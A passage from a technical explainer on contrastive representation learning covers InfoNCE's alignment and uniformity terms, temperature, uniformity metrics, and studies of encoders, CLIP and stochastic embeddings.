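Negatives push an anchor hardest when they are about 39 degrees away at τ = 0.5 and about 18 degrees away at τ = 0.1. If neighbours surround the anchor evenly, their pushes cancel, but at the edge of a cluster they move it outward into emptier space.

Wang and Liu found that a lower temperature went with a more even spread on CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), as on CIFAR-10. They also tried a version of the loss that keeps only each anchor's nearest negatives. Evenness then depended much less on temperature, which fits the idea that a low temperature works mainly by singling out near neighbours.

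As τ goes to infinity, the loss approaches the average similarity of negatives minus the similarity of partners, up to scale and a constant. This simplified loss performed badly, but it became competitive with InfoNCE when Wang and Liu restricted it to the nearest negatives. So the exponential in InfoNCE seems to matter mainly because it gives more weight to nearby negatives.

### Why only an even spread minimises the second term

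When embeddings are spread evenly, the pushes on each one cancel, so the even spread is a point of balance. Full collapse is also a point of balance, so proving that the even spread is the only best arrangement takes another argument.

It helps to begin with a simpler quantity, the average of exp(βu·w) over all pairs of independently drawn embeddings. On the circle, this average is a sum of separate contributions from different kinds of unevenness. At τ = 0.5, so β = 2, it equals

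$$2.28 + 3.18\,m_1^2 + 1.38\,m_2^2 + 0.43\,m_3^2 + 0.10\,m_4^2 + \dots$$

The quantity m_k is the length of the average of the unit vectors obtained by multiplying every embedding's angle by k. If the embeddings cluster on one side of the circle, m₁ is large. If they cluster at two opposite spots, m₂ is large, and larger values of k capture finer patterns. Every coefficient in the infinite sum is positive, so any unevenness raises the average above 2.28, its value for the uniform distribution, which is the only one that makes all the m_k zero. In higher dimensions, functions called spherical harmonics replace these patterns, and their coefficients are also positive.

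InfoNCE, however, takes the logarithm of the crowding at each anchor before averaging over anchors. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. So if crowding varied enough from place to place, an uneven distribution could in principle have higher average crowding than the uniform one but a lower second term.

*Shared Gaussianization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rules this out with a short proof. Suppose a distribution minimises the second term, but some of its embeddings lie in less crowded places than others. If we move a small fraction of the embeddings, taken in equal proportion from everywhere, to the least crowded of the occupied places, the moved embeddings become less crowded. Because similarity is symmetric, they crowd the others only as much as the others crowd them, which is as little as possible among the occupied places. To first order, the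 move therefore lowers the second term, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its minimum.

So at the minimum, all occupied places must be equally crowded. Every anchor then has the same value, so the average of the logarithms equals the logarithm of the average. The simpler argument now applies, and it shows that the distribution must be uniform.

The result determines the distribution of the embeddings but not which image goes where. Wang and Liu observe that swapping the embeddings of two images, together with those of their views, leaves the loss unchanged. An arrangement with cats beside cats can therefore have the same loss as one with cats beside lorries, though the first is much more useful. Encoders tend to find the first kind, which the minimum of the loss cannot explain. Wang and Liu attribute this to strong alterations of the images and the network's capacity for abstraction.

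### Measuring the two properties separately

The two terms of the limit depend on the temperature, so they are awkward for comparing encoders trained at different temperatures. Wang and Isola therefore defined a fixed measure for each property. The alignment loss is the average squared distance between partners:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert u - v\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v]$$

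(Their general definition allows other powers of the distance.) It is 0 when partners coincide and 2 when they are perpendicular. The uniformity loss uses pairs of independently drawn embeddings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{-t\lVert u - w\rVert^2}$$

The exponential in this formula is a Gaussian potential. It is 1 for two embeddings at the same point and falls quickly as they move apart, at a rate set by t, usually 2. A lower value of the formula means the embeddings are spread more evenly. Wang and Isola also trained with a weighted sum of the two measures as the loss, which worked about as well as contrastive learning.

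The average similarity of unrelated embeddings looks like a simpler measure of the same thing, but it fails badly. For independent draws,

$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot w] = \lVert \mathbb{E}[u] \rVert^2$$

which is zero whenever the mean of the embeddings lies at the centre of the sphere. Put half the embeddings at one point and half at the opposite point, and this measure is at its minimum, although the encoder can only tell two kinds of input apart. On the circle, the average similarity is m₁² and ignores all the finer patterns. The same flaw affects InfoNCE at very high temperatures, where the pushes depend on average similarity alone.

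Adding variances and covariances to the measure doesn't fix it, because four equal clumps at quarter-turns around the circle have the same mean and covariances as a uniform distribution. In d dimensions, the same is true of 2d equal clumps, one at each end of every axis. Zhao and colleagues prove that such clumps are among the ideal solutions of VICReg, a method that uses no negatives and instead controls the variances and covariances of the network's outputs.

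The Gaussian potential detects every pattern, because it is the exponential from InfoNCE in another form. For vectors of length one,

$$e^{-t\lVert u - w\rVert^2} = e^{-2t}\, e^{2t\, u\cdot w}$$

so t = 2 corresponds to β = 4, or τ = 0.25. The remaining difference is that the uniformity loss takes the logarithm after averaging over both embeddings, whereas InfoNCE takes it once for each anchor.

How well the uniformity loss can replace InfoNCE's second term depends on t. Zhao and colleagues measure the uniformity excess, the amount by which that second term exceeds its value for a uniform distribution. They prove that the amount by which the uniformity loss exceeds its own minimum bounds this quantity, up to a constant factor, if and only if t is at least β/2. The usual t = 2 meets this condition for temperatures of 0.25 and above. At lower temperatures, a fine pattern in the embeddings can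 raise InfoNCE a lot while barely changing the uniformity loss.

They then checked this by training small encoders on artificial data, with eight-dimensional embeddings and τ = 0.2, where the condition requires t to be at least 2.5. Each encoder's loss also included an alignment term.

| What the training used to spread the embeddings | Uniformity excess after training |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances only | 0.29 |
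| Gaussian potential, t = 1 | 0.18 |
| Gaussian potential, t = 2 | 0.037 |
| Gaussian potential, t = 2.5 | 0.022 |
| Gaussian potential, t = 5 | 0.010 |
| InfoNCE | 0.021 |

All the encoders aligned their views well, so they differ in how evenly they spread the embeddings. An encoder trained just below the threshold of t = 2.5 spreads them only slightly less evenly. The condition concerns the worst pattern a distribution could have, which trained encoders don't necessarily have. The results are averages over two or three runs on artificial data, so the exact numbers matter less than the large gap between matching moments and matching the whole distribution.

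A uniformity loss is hard to interpret without knowing its minimum, which depends on the dimension. If all embeddings collapse to one point, the loss is 0 in any dimension. In high dimensions, two random points on the sphere are almost always at a squared distance close to 2, so at t = 2 the potential is close to e^(−4) and the loss close to −4. The minimum is about −3.94 in 128 dimensions, −2.08 on the ordinary sphere in three dimensions, and −1.58 on the circle. A loss of −2 is therefore nearly optimal in three dimensions but rather poor in 128.

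The measure is also not very sensitive to dimensional collapse. Embeddings spread evenly over only 64 of 128 dimensions score about −3.88, just 0.06 above the minimum, whereas two opposite clumps score −0.69.

### The second term as an entropy

Statisticians often estimate a density by replacing each data point with a smooth patch and averaging the patches, a method known as kernel density estimation. On the hypersphere, the patches can be von Mises-Fisher distributions. With concentration β, the estimated density at u is

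$$\hat p(u) = C(\beta)\, \mathbb{E}_w\, e^{\beta u\cdot w} = C(\beta)\, g(u)$$

The crowding g(u) is thus a density estimate without its constant. Taking logarithms and averaging over u turns the second term of the loss into

$$\mathbb{E}_u \log g(u) = \mathbb{E}_u \log \hat p(u) - \log C(\beta)$$

The entropy of a distribution is the average negative logarithm of its density, and it is larger when the distribution is more spread out. The second term therefore estimates negative entropy, up to a constant, so lowering it during training raises the estimated entropy. The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions on the sphere.

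Strictly, the formula compares the distribution with a blurred copy of itself, so Cai and colleagues write it as a cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of one distribution's density at points drawn from another. Because of the blurring, the cross-entropy stays finite even when the embeddings have no density. For a collapsed encoder on the ordinary sphere, the true entropy is minus infinity, but the cross-entropy at τ = 0.5 is about 1.13, compared with 2.53 for an even spread. However, blurring mostly removes patterns finer than the patches. Lowering the temperature narrows the patches and preserves more detail.

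Cai and colleagues also use the entropy reading to ask what happens when views align better in some places than in others. Write a(z) for the average similarity between an embedding at z and its partners. If a(z) stays fixed while the embeddings redistribute themselves, and the blur is ignored, the loss has a single best density:

$$\rho^{*}(z) \propto e^{a(z)/\tau}$$

Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. If partners have a similarity of 0.9 in one region and 0.7 in another, the first region is 1.5 times as dense as the second at τ = 0.5 and 7.4 times as dense at τ = 0.1. On this view, entropy is a tie-breaker that spreads embeddings among regions where views align about equally well.

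Assuming that a(z) stays fixed limits what this can explain about training, because changing the weights both moves the embeddings and changes how well their views align. If an encoder aligned all views perfectly, a(z) would be the same everywhere and the Gibbs distribution would be uniform at any temperature. Wang and Liu's encoders spread embeddings more evenly at lower temperatures, whereas with a fixed, uneven a(z), lower temperatures should make the spread less even.

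The entropy reading also shows where the theorem stops applying to CLIP. Its derivation draws u and w from the same marginal distribution, but when CLIP compares a photograph with captions, u comes from the photographs and w from the captions. The second term then measures how densely captions crowd around each photograph. Training can lower it by spreading everything out or by moving photographs to places with few captions. Cai and colleagues show that this mismatch adds a term to the loss that rewards differences between the two distributions. The added term works against the pull between each photograph and its caption, but in their analysis the two can settle into a balance where matching works well and photographs and captions still occupy different regions. They found such a gap in pretrained CLIP-type models that also retrieved matching pairs well.

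### Measuring the distance from the best possible loss

When both views have the same marginal distribution, the two minima are compatible: an encoder can give partners identical embeddings and spread the items evenly. The best possible value of the limit is then

$$\mathcal{L}^{*} = -\beta + \log g_0$$

where g₀ is the crowding under a uniform distribution, which is the same at every point. Subtracting this from the loss gives an identity that Zhao and colleagues state exactly:

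$$\mathcal{L}_\infty - \mathcal{L}^{*} = \beta\left(1 - \mathbb{E}[u\cdot v]\right) + \left(\mathbb{E}_u \log g(u) - \log g_0\right)$$

The first part is the penalty for misalignment and the second is the uniformity excess. Neither can be negative, so a low value of one can't offset a high value of the other, and the loss reaches its minimum only when both are zero.

On the ordinary sphere, with d = 3, all of this can be worked out by hand. Archimedes showed that slices of equal thickness cut from a sphere have equal surface area. If w is uniform, its similarity to any fixed u is therefore equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and

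$$g_0 = \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} e^{\beta s}\, ds = \frac{\sinh \beta}{\beta}$$

At τ = 0.5, β is 2 and g₀ is 1.81, so the lowest possible loss is −2 + ln(sinh 2 / 2), or about −1.40. A collapsed encoder aligns partners perfectly, which contributes −2, but its crowding is e² everywhere, which adds 2, so its loss is 0.

The table gives the loss for several other arrangements, along with the excess at two temperatures. Partners coincide unless the first column states otherwise.

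| Arrangement of the embeddings | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Excess, τ = 0.5 | Excess, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the sphere | −1.405 | 0 | 0 |
| Six equal clumps, at the ends of the three axes | −1.347 | 0.057 | 1.20 |
| Even over the sphere, average partner similarity 0.9 | −1.205 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| Even around the equator only | −1.176 | 0.229 | 0.94 |
| Two equal clumps, at opposite poles | −0.675 | 0.730 | 2.30 |
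| All at one point (collapse) | 0 | 1.405 | 3.00 |
| Even over the sphere, partners unrelated | 0.595 | 2.000 | 10.00 |

The last row describes an encoder that scatters every view at random. It has perfect uniformity but a higher loss than a collapsed encoder at both temperatures. Spreading the embeddings out lowers the loss only if views of the same item stay together.

At τ = 0.5, the six clumps raise the loss less than a third as much as a partner similarity of 0.9 does, so merging inputs into a few well-separated clumps raises an encoder's loss very little. At τ = 0.1, the clumps raise the loss more than the imperfect alignment does. The uniform distribution is optimal at every temperature, but real encoders don't reach it, and at high temperatures breaking up the last clumps would lower the loss only slightly. This may be why Wang and Liu measured a more even spread at low temperatures.

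## Hundreds of trained encoders: do alignment and uniformity predict usefulness?

An encoder with perfect alignment and perfect uniformity has the lowest possible InfoNCE loss, but the theorem doesn't cover classification, search or other uses of embeddings. In 2020 Wang and Isola tested whether the two properties also matter in practice by training 523 encoders without labels and measuring how useful each one was.

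| Training data | Encoders | Task used to judge them |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, photographs in ten classes | 306 | Naming the class |
| NYU-Depth-V2, indoor scenes | 64 | Estimating the distance to each point |
| ImageNet-100, a 100-class part of ImageNet | 45 | Naming the class |
| BookCorpus, sentences from books | 108 | Telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones |

Wang and Isola trained some encoders on InfoNCE, some on the alignment and uniformity losses, and some on weighted mixtures of all three. They also varied the temperature, the batch size, the number of dimensions, the length of training, the starting weights, and the t in the uniformity loss. They then froze each encoder, trained a small predictor on its features, and plotted the predictor's performance against the encoder's alignment and uniformity. In all four plots, the encoders with low values on both metrics did well.

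Differences in dimension may explain part of this agreement, because the lowest possible uniformity loss is much higher in two dimensions than in 128. The two-dimensional STL-10 encoders classified only 28% to 31% of images correctly, probably because two numbers hold so little information. They would have both high uniformity loss and low accuracy even if evenness had no effect on accuracy. About half of the STL-10 encoders shared the same dimension and batch size, so comparisons among those are safer.

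### Training on the two metrics alone

If InfoNCE works by improving alignment and uniformity, training on a weighted sum of the alignment and uniformity losses should work about as well. The table compares the best encoder trained each way. Wang and Isola chose the best encoders by cross-validation on the training set for every task except full ImageNet. There, they trained one encoder on the weighted sum and compared it with published results for InfoNCE.

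| Task | Best with InfoNCE | Best with the two metrics |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 80.46% | 81.15% |
| ImageNet-100, accuracy | 72.80% | 74.60% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 67.5% | 67.69% |
| Depth, error from the fifth layer (lower is better) | 0.7024 | 0.7014 |
| Depth, error from the fourth layer (lower is better) | 0.7575 | 0.7592 |
| Film reviews, accuracy | 77.51% | 73.76% |
| Product reviews, accuracy | 83.86% | 80.95% |

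For images, the two losses perform about equally well. The lead on STL-10 is about 55 of 8,000 held-out images, and which loss does better on depth prediction depends on the layer. Only ImageNet-100 shows a clear gain. Temperature mattered much more than the choice of loss. The accuracy of STL-10 encoders trained on InfoNCE ranged from 56% at τ = 5 to 80% at τ = 0.19.

Wang and Isola suggest that encoders trained on the two metrics can beat those trained with InfoNCE because InfoNCE approaches its limit only with very many negatives. Their results give this explanation little support, since a shortage of negatives should matter less in larger batches. At τ = 0.5, the lead shrank only from 5.1 points with a batch of 16 to 4.1 points with a batch of 768, and at τ = 0.07 it grew from 4.2 to 5.3 points, so most of the lead at these temperatures probably comes from the temperatures themselves.

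The sentence encoders are an exception, losing three to four points, probably because of how their partners are chosen. Two crops of a photograph show the same thing, but BookCorpus partners are neighbouring sentences, which usually differ in meaning. Pulling them together until they coincide would erase differences needed to classify reviews. InfoNCE stops pulling once a partner is closer than the other candidates, while the alignment loss keeps pulling until the distance is zero.

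### How much of each

Wang and Isola also varied the relative weights of the two losses on STL-10, keeping the weight of the uniformity loss at 1. The encoders produce 128-dimensional embeddings and were trained with a batch size of 768.

| Weight of the alignment loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% |
| 0.0025 | 36.3% |
| 0.025 | 57.9% |
| 0.25 | 76.8% |
| 0.75 | 80.9% |
| 1.25 | 80.8% |

An encoder trained for uniformity alone gives accuracy not much better than guessing, which would score 10%, because nothing in its training brings two views of the same photograph together. When alignment far outweighed uniformity, the encoders collapsed, producing the same vector for every image, so a classifier could only guess. Accuracy has a broad peak between these extremes. Wang and Isola found little loss of quality as long as the alignment weight stayed below about four times the uniformity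 weight.

### Do the metrics cause the usefulness?

The weighting experiment is better evidence of a cause than the plots because it changes the objective without changing the network or data. Wang and Isola went further by fine-tuning an STL-10 encoder that had been trained on InfoNCE at τ = 2.5, far above the best temperature. Fine-tuning on alignment alone improved alignment but worsened uniformity and accuracy. Fine-tuning on uniformity alone improved uniformity but worsened alignment and accuracy. Fine-tuning on both steadily raised accuracy.

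The first two runs are controls, which show that extra training alone doesn't help. The experiment therefore supports the causal claim that, for this network and these image alterations, using the losses to add whichever property is missing improves the features. It doesn't show that every change that improves the metrics would help. An encoder at τ = 2.5 also starts out very uneven, so it had plenty of room to improve.

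Good alignment and uniformity values do not guarantee useful embeddings. Swapping embeddings between photographs can put cats beside lorries without changing either metric or the loss. The metrics can predict usefulness only because real networks tend to put similar images together.

### Does even spreading break up natural groups?

Wang and Liu argue that too much uniformity is harmful, because the close negatives that InfoNCE pushes away are often images of the same kind.

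Suppose an encoder maps four photographs, two of cats and two of lorries, to points on a circle. All views of a photograph map to the same point, and each photograph is compared with the other three.

| Positions of the cats | Positions of the lorries | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° and 10° | 180° and 190° | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0° and 90° | 180° and 270° | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| 0° and 180° | 90° and 270° | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

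The tight groups, which look best to a person, have the highest loss. The other two arrangements have the same loss, but a straight line can separate cats from lorries only when the cats are next to each other.

To measure the effect, Wang and Liu computed the average similarity between images of the same class, which they call tolerance. They compared ordinary InfoNCE with their version that pushes only on each anchor's nearest negatives. These are the results for CIFAR-10:

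| Loss | τ | Uniformity loss | Same-class similarity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 0.07 | −3.86 | 0.04 | 79.8% |
| InfoNCE | 0.3 | −3.60 | 0.18 | 83.3% |
| InfoNCE | 1 | −2.96 | 0.37 | 82.2% |
| Nearest negatives only | 0.07 | −3.88 | 0.03 | 79.2% |
| Nearest negatives only | 0.7 | −3.87 | 0.03 | 84.2% |

The first three rows fit the objection, since the most even encoder is the least accurate. The last row is hard to reconcile with it, because that encoder is just as even as the one in the first row and has slightly lower same-class similarity, yet it is more than four points more accurate. The same comparison on CIFAR-100 gives 57.5% against 51.8%. On ImageNet-100, InfoNCE at τ = 0.3 stayed narrowly ahead, with 75.1% against 74.7%, so a very even spread reduced accuracy very little.

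Both weak encoders in the table used a low temperature. Wang and Liu also found that, with ordinary InfoNCE, partners were less similar at low temperatures, perhaps because the nearest negatives often look much like the partner. Poor alignment may therefore explain at least part of the damage they attribute to uniformity.

In high dimensions, a class can also fill its own region of the sphere without its members being close together on average, so low same-class similarity doesn't necessarily make classes hard to separate. If embeddings are spread perfectly evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with all the cats in one half and all the lorries in the other, a linear classifier can separate them without error. The average of the cat embeddings has a length of about √(2/(πd)), and the average similarity between two cats is the square of that, 2/(πd). For d = 128 this is 0.005. A similar calculation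 for ten perfectly separable classes gives about 0.02, close to the 0.03 in the table. Low same-class similarity is a bigger problem for clustering programs, which look for dense groups with gaps between them.

The loss may even encourage some grouping. Cheng, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding InfoNCE*, start from the fact that different photographs can produce nearly the same view, such as a patch of grey fur. Let c₁ be the probability that one photograph yields both view i and view j, and c₂ the probability of getting the two views from independently chosen photographs. With n candidates, they derive that training moves the softmax probability of the pair towards

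$$P_{ij} = \frac{c_1}{c_1 + (n-1)\,c_2}$$

Views that often come from the same source therefore end up closer together than they would by chance, and photographs of two cats can become neighbours because they share similar crops. In a test with three artificial kinds of view, the formula predicted 0.00122 for one pair and 0.00094 for another, and Cheng and colleagues measured 0.00115 and 0.00096. Nobody knows these probabilities for real photographs, and images that share crops don't always belong to the same class. For example, photographs of cows and footballers could end up close together because both contain grass.

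A practical answer is to change the temperature during training. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) does this on the grounds that no fixed temperature can both spread embeddings evenly and preserve the groups.

### Does the uniformity loss miss dimensional collapse?

In *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that a good measure of uniformity should get worse when a useless coordinate is added, and object that the uniformity loss does not. For example, if embeddings are spread evenly around a circle and each is given a third coordinate that is always zero, all distances stay the same. The loss is therefore still −1.58, although the embeddings now occupy only the equator of a sphere.

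Comparing the loss with its minimum for a sphere, −2.08, partly answers this, but in high dimensions the gap between them is tiny. Fang and colleagues found that the loss hardly changed even when they set 80% of the coordinates to zero.

They also object that duplicating the dataset changes the loss. Two opposite points have a uniformity loss of −8, but two copies of each give −1.10, because the copies form new pairs at distance zero. This is a minor fault in how programs estimate the loss from a finite sample. With 10,000 well-spread images, duplication changes the loss by less than 0.01.

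Their replacement is based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. They treat the embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measure its distance from an ideal cloud:

$$W_2 = \sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + 1 + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma - \frac{2}{\sqrt{d}}\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^{1/2}}$$

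Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the embeddings fill only k of the d dimensions evenly, the formula reduces to √(2 − 2√(k/d)). The table applies both measures to some simple arrangements in 128 dimensions, and lower is better for both.

| Arrangement | Uniformity loss | W₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Even over all 128 dimensions | −3.94 | 0 |
| Even over 64 dimensions | −3.88 | 0.77 |
| Even over 26 dimensions | −3.70 | 1.05 |
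| 256 equal clumps, at both ends of every axis | −3.81 | 0 |
| All at one point | 0 | 1.41 |

W₂ is very sensitive to lost dimensions, as Fang and colleagues intended. But it uses only means and covariances, so it gives a perfect score to the 256 clumps, even though an encoder like that could distinguish only 256 kinds of input. Each measure misses something the other detects, and Fang and colleagues note that their list of requirements for a good measure may be incomplete.

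The uniformity loss uses the same kind of exponential as InfoNCE, so it is a fairly accurate measure of how much InfoNCE can still gain from spreading the embeddings. But it leaves out something that matters for usefulness, as Fang and colleagues showed by adding each measure to the training loss of existing methods. The table gives linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-100.

| Method | Unchanged | With uniformity loss | With W₂ |
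|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 60.3% | 61.2% | 63.7% |
| BYOL | 63.7% | 62.7% | 65.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 68.2% | 68.4% | 68.5% |
| Zero-CL | 68.5% | 68.4% | 68.6% |

MoCo v2 is a contrastive method that uses a queue of earlier embeddings as negatives, and BYOL uses no negatives. Both had dimensional collapse, and W₂ improved both. It barely helped Barlow Twins and Zero-CL, which already discourage redundant coordinates. W₂ made alignment worse in all four methods, and much worse in MoCo v2 and BYOL, yet accuracy rose.

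The results for the unchanged methods also show that alignment and uniformity are poor guides to accuracy when comparing encoders trained in different ways. BYOL had a lower alignment loss than Barlow Twins (0.33 against 0.75), but Barlow Twins was more accurate. SimCLR spread its embeddings much more evenly than BYOL, with a uniformity loss of −3.75 against −2.87, but the two had almost the same accuracy.

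### Current image-text and text models

Among CLIP models, the 2020 finding holds up reasonably well. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) fits a linear formula to predict how well a model classifies images without further training. Alignment and the uniformity of the image embeddings together explain most of the differences between models, though neither predicts performance well alone. Adding the uniformity of the text embeddings doesn't help, because it rises and falls with that of the images. The study also tests the formula on image encoders left out of the fit, to guard against overfitting. These models are all trained in a similar way, as were most of Wang and Isola's encoders for each dataset.

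Moving pictures and captions closer together after training is less reliable. Suppose an image of a cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "cat" and 0.28 to "dog", and a correction raises these to 0.50 and 0.52. The image is now closer to its true caption, but the model classifies it as "dog". Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that such corrections don't consistently improve CLIP's accuracy. When accuracy fell, the predictions had become concentrated on a few classes. Classification depends on the margin between an image's similarity to the right caption and its similarity to the others, which the average similarity of true pairs doesn't measure.

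For text models, most of the evidence suggests that alignment and uniformity don't predict usefulness. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026) compares English and Japanese models of about 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. The best performer in every setting was an existing language model adapted to produce embeddings. At 0.5 billion parameters, the model with the best alignment performed worst of the three. Training for embeddings also made some models' embeddings less uniform. For example, the uniformity loss of a small Japanese encoder rose from −1.80 to −0.99. *llm-jp-modernbert* (2025) reports no correlation between the metrics' values before and after supervised fine-tuning, so measuring them before fine-tuning doesn't help either.

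A more local measure looks promising. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, tested 25 current text models on five tasks, including search and matching sentences with their translations. They measured how much a text's nearest neighbours overlap with those of its partner. This overlap correlated strongly with performance, and the highest correlation they report for any of their measures is 0.97. Alignment can be good even when the neighbours differ, because it averages the distance between partners and ignores which other texts lie nearby. The correlations come from the same tasks the measure is meant to predict, so they don't yet show that it can pick the best model for a new task.

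## A stochastic encoder whose learned variance fell to zero

Patches can cover a sphere as evenly as points can, yet the encoders in everyday use output points. There are two separate reasons.

Contrastive encoders are deterministic for two reasons. People build them without random sampling, and the loss is generally higher when an encoder spreads an input over a patch of the hypersphere instead of mapping it to a single point. If an encoder can add random noise to its embeddings and training can adjust the amount, InfoNCE therefore pushes the amount towards zero.

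Ordinary encoders provide no evidence for the second reason because they cannot add noise. In 2021, researchers at Apple built an encoder with the ability to add it.

### Sampling inside SimCLR

Ramapuram, Busbridge and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Contrastive Learning*, inserted a random draw into one of SimCLR's two branches. Their model processes a pair of views as follows:

1. The main network turns each view into a feature vector of 2,048 numbers.
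2. The first view's features go straight to SimCLR's small extra network, which produces the embedding for the loss.
3. The second view's features go through a layer that outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The program then draws z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise.
4. Another layer expands z back to the original size, and the extra network turns the result into the second embedding.

Training can adjust σ like any other output of the network, because the gradient of the loss passes through the formula for z. The loss is ordinary InfoNCE, with no term for σ.

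With this design, the learned variance collapsed to 0 during training, so the encoder became deterministic even though it could output a distribution. Ramapuram and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any constraint on the distribution of z.

To get useful estimates of uncertainty, a modified version of the model uses the first view to set the second view's variance, while the second view still sets its own mean. The network therefore has to estimate the uncertainty of one crop from another crop of the same photograph. This change kept some noise in the model, and the encoder relied on that noise more when z had fewer dimensions. It is less clear why the change works. An encoder that gave every view a variance of zero would still remove all the noise, so the lowest possible loss is the same as before. Perhaps the change only makes that solution harder to find in training.

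Ramapuram and colleagues also built a version that draws random bits instead of Gaussian numbers. The table gives the accuracy of both versions, with ResNet-50 as the main network throughout. "Frozen" results come from a linear probe, and "fine-tuned" results come from training the main network further on the labels.

| Model | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned | ImageNet, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned |
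|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.67% | 94.35% | 71.34% | 76.37% |
| With Gaussian noise | 92.40% | 96.08% | not tested | not tested |
| With random bits | 91.96% | 96.42% | 67.00% | 77.49% |
| Trained on labels only | – | 95.00% | – | 76.13% |

Sampling helped a little on CIFAR-10 and after fine-tuning. On ImageNet with frozen features, the random bits lowered accuracy by more than four points, and by more than nine with a larger network, ResNet-200 (64.25% against 73.52%). These results are weak evidence about whether distributions make better embeddings, because the classifier uses the features from before the random draw, which are still one fixed vector per image.

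### What noise costs

The collapse of the variance follows from the InfoNCE formula. Suppose that an encoder draws the embedding u of a view at random from a patch around a direction m. All the draws have length one, but they point in slightly different directions, so their average is shorter than one:

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid \text{view}] = \rho\, m$$

Here m has length one and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Without noise, ρ is 1, and it shrinks as the patch widens. On the ordinary sphere, ρ = 0.9 corresponds to a von Mises-Fisher patch with κ = 10. In several hundred dimensions, with the same ρ, nearly every draw lies about 26 degrees from m.

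Now take an encoder that is ideal apart from this noise. The two views of an item share the same m, and the directions m cover the sphere evenly. If the noise is equally likely to go in any direction from m, the embeddings still cover the sphere evenly, so the uniformity term of the loss stays at its minimum. The alignment term gets worse. Since the program draws the noise for each view independently, the average similarity of partners is the dot product of the two averages:

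$$\mathbb{E}[u\cdot v] = \rho m \cdot \rho m = \rho^2$$

Without noise it would be 1, so the noise adds β(1 − ρ²) to the loss. This increase is larger at lower temperatures. For ρ = 0.9, it is 0.38 at τ = 0.5 and 1.9 at τ = 0.1.

Because every embedding has length one, 1 − ρ² is the variance of the draws around their average. The noise therefore adds β times the variance to the loss. Even a small variance raises the loss slightly, and no other term offsets the increase. Noise in only one branch, as in the Apple model, adds β(1 − ρ), which is 0.2 and 1.0 for the same patch.

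The formula describes noise in the final embedding, but the Apple model adds noise earlier, before the extra network. Training could therefore have made the noise harmless in other ways, such as making μ so large that σ hardly mattered, but shrinking σ is the most direct way.

The same penalty on variance appears in losses based on distance. *Improved Probabilistic Image-Text Representations* (2023) represents pictures and captions as Gaussian distributions and measures a distance between them that includes their variances. Even between two identical distributions, this distance is twice the total variance of either one. For a picture and caption that certainly match, minimising this distance drives both variances to zero.

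### Can noise help an uneven encoder?

Real encoders don't cover the sphere evenly, and noise might help them by filling in the gaps. To rule this out, it is convenient to write the loss for one anchor as

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{\beta\, u\cdot(w_i - v)}\right)$$

where v is the partner's embedding and w₁, …, w_M are those of the negatives. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least as large as the function's value at the average input. The expression above is convex in the embeddings of the partner and negatives when the anchor is fixed, and convex in the anchor when the others are fixed. This allows two steps, assuming that ρ is the same for every input.

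First, hold the anchor fixed and average over the noise in all the other embeddings. By Jensen's inequality, the result is at least the loss with each of those embeddings replaced by its average, which multiplies every similarity by ρ. Then average over the noise in the anchor, which multiplies every similarity by ρ again. Together, the steps give

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(\beta) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{noiseless}}(\rho^2\beta)$$

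where the noiseless encoder outputs the directions m. At best, then, noise has the same effect as a higher temperature. With ρ = 0.9, a temperature of 0.1 becomes 0.123. The inequality holds for any number of negatives. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) uses the same two steps, negatives first and then the anchor, to find a lower limit on the InfoNCE loss of embeddings whose length is limited.

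If the two views of each item share the same direction m, a higher temperature can't lower the noiseless loss. The partner's similarity is then 1, no negative can exceed it, and raising β only makes the partner more probable. Therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{noisy}}(\beta) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{noiseless}}(\rho^2\beta) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{noiseless}}(\beta)$$

and noise can't help, however uneven the arrangement of the items.

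The table shows how much the loss with unlimited negatives rises when three encoders on the ordinary sphere add von Mises-Fisher noise with ρ = 0.9 to both views.

| Arrangement before adding noise | Cost of noise, τ = 0.5 | Cost of noise, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even over the sphere | 0.38 | 1.90 |
| Two equal clumps, at opposite poles | 0.07 | 0.72 |
| All at one point (collapse) | 0.04 | 0.72 |

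Noise raises the loss less for the uneven encoders because it fills some of the gaps. But it still raises their loss in every case, and the increase grows as the items spread out.

### When the views already disagree

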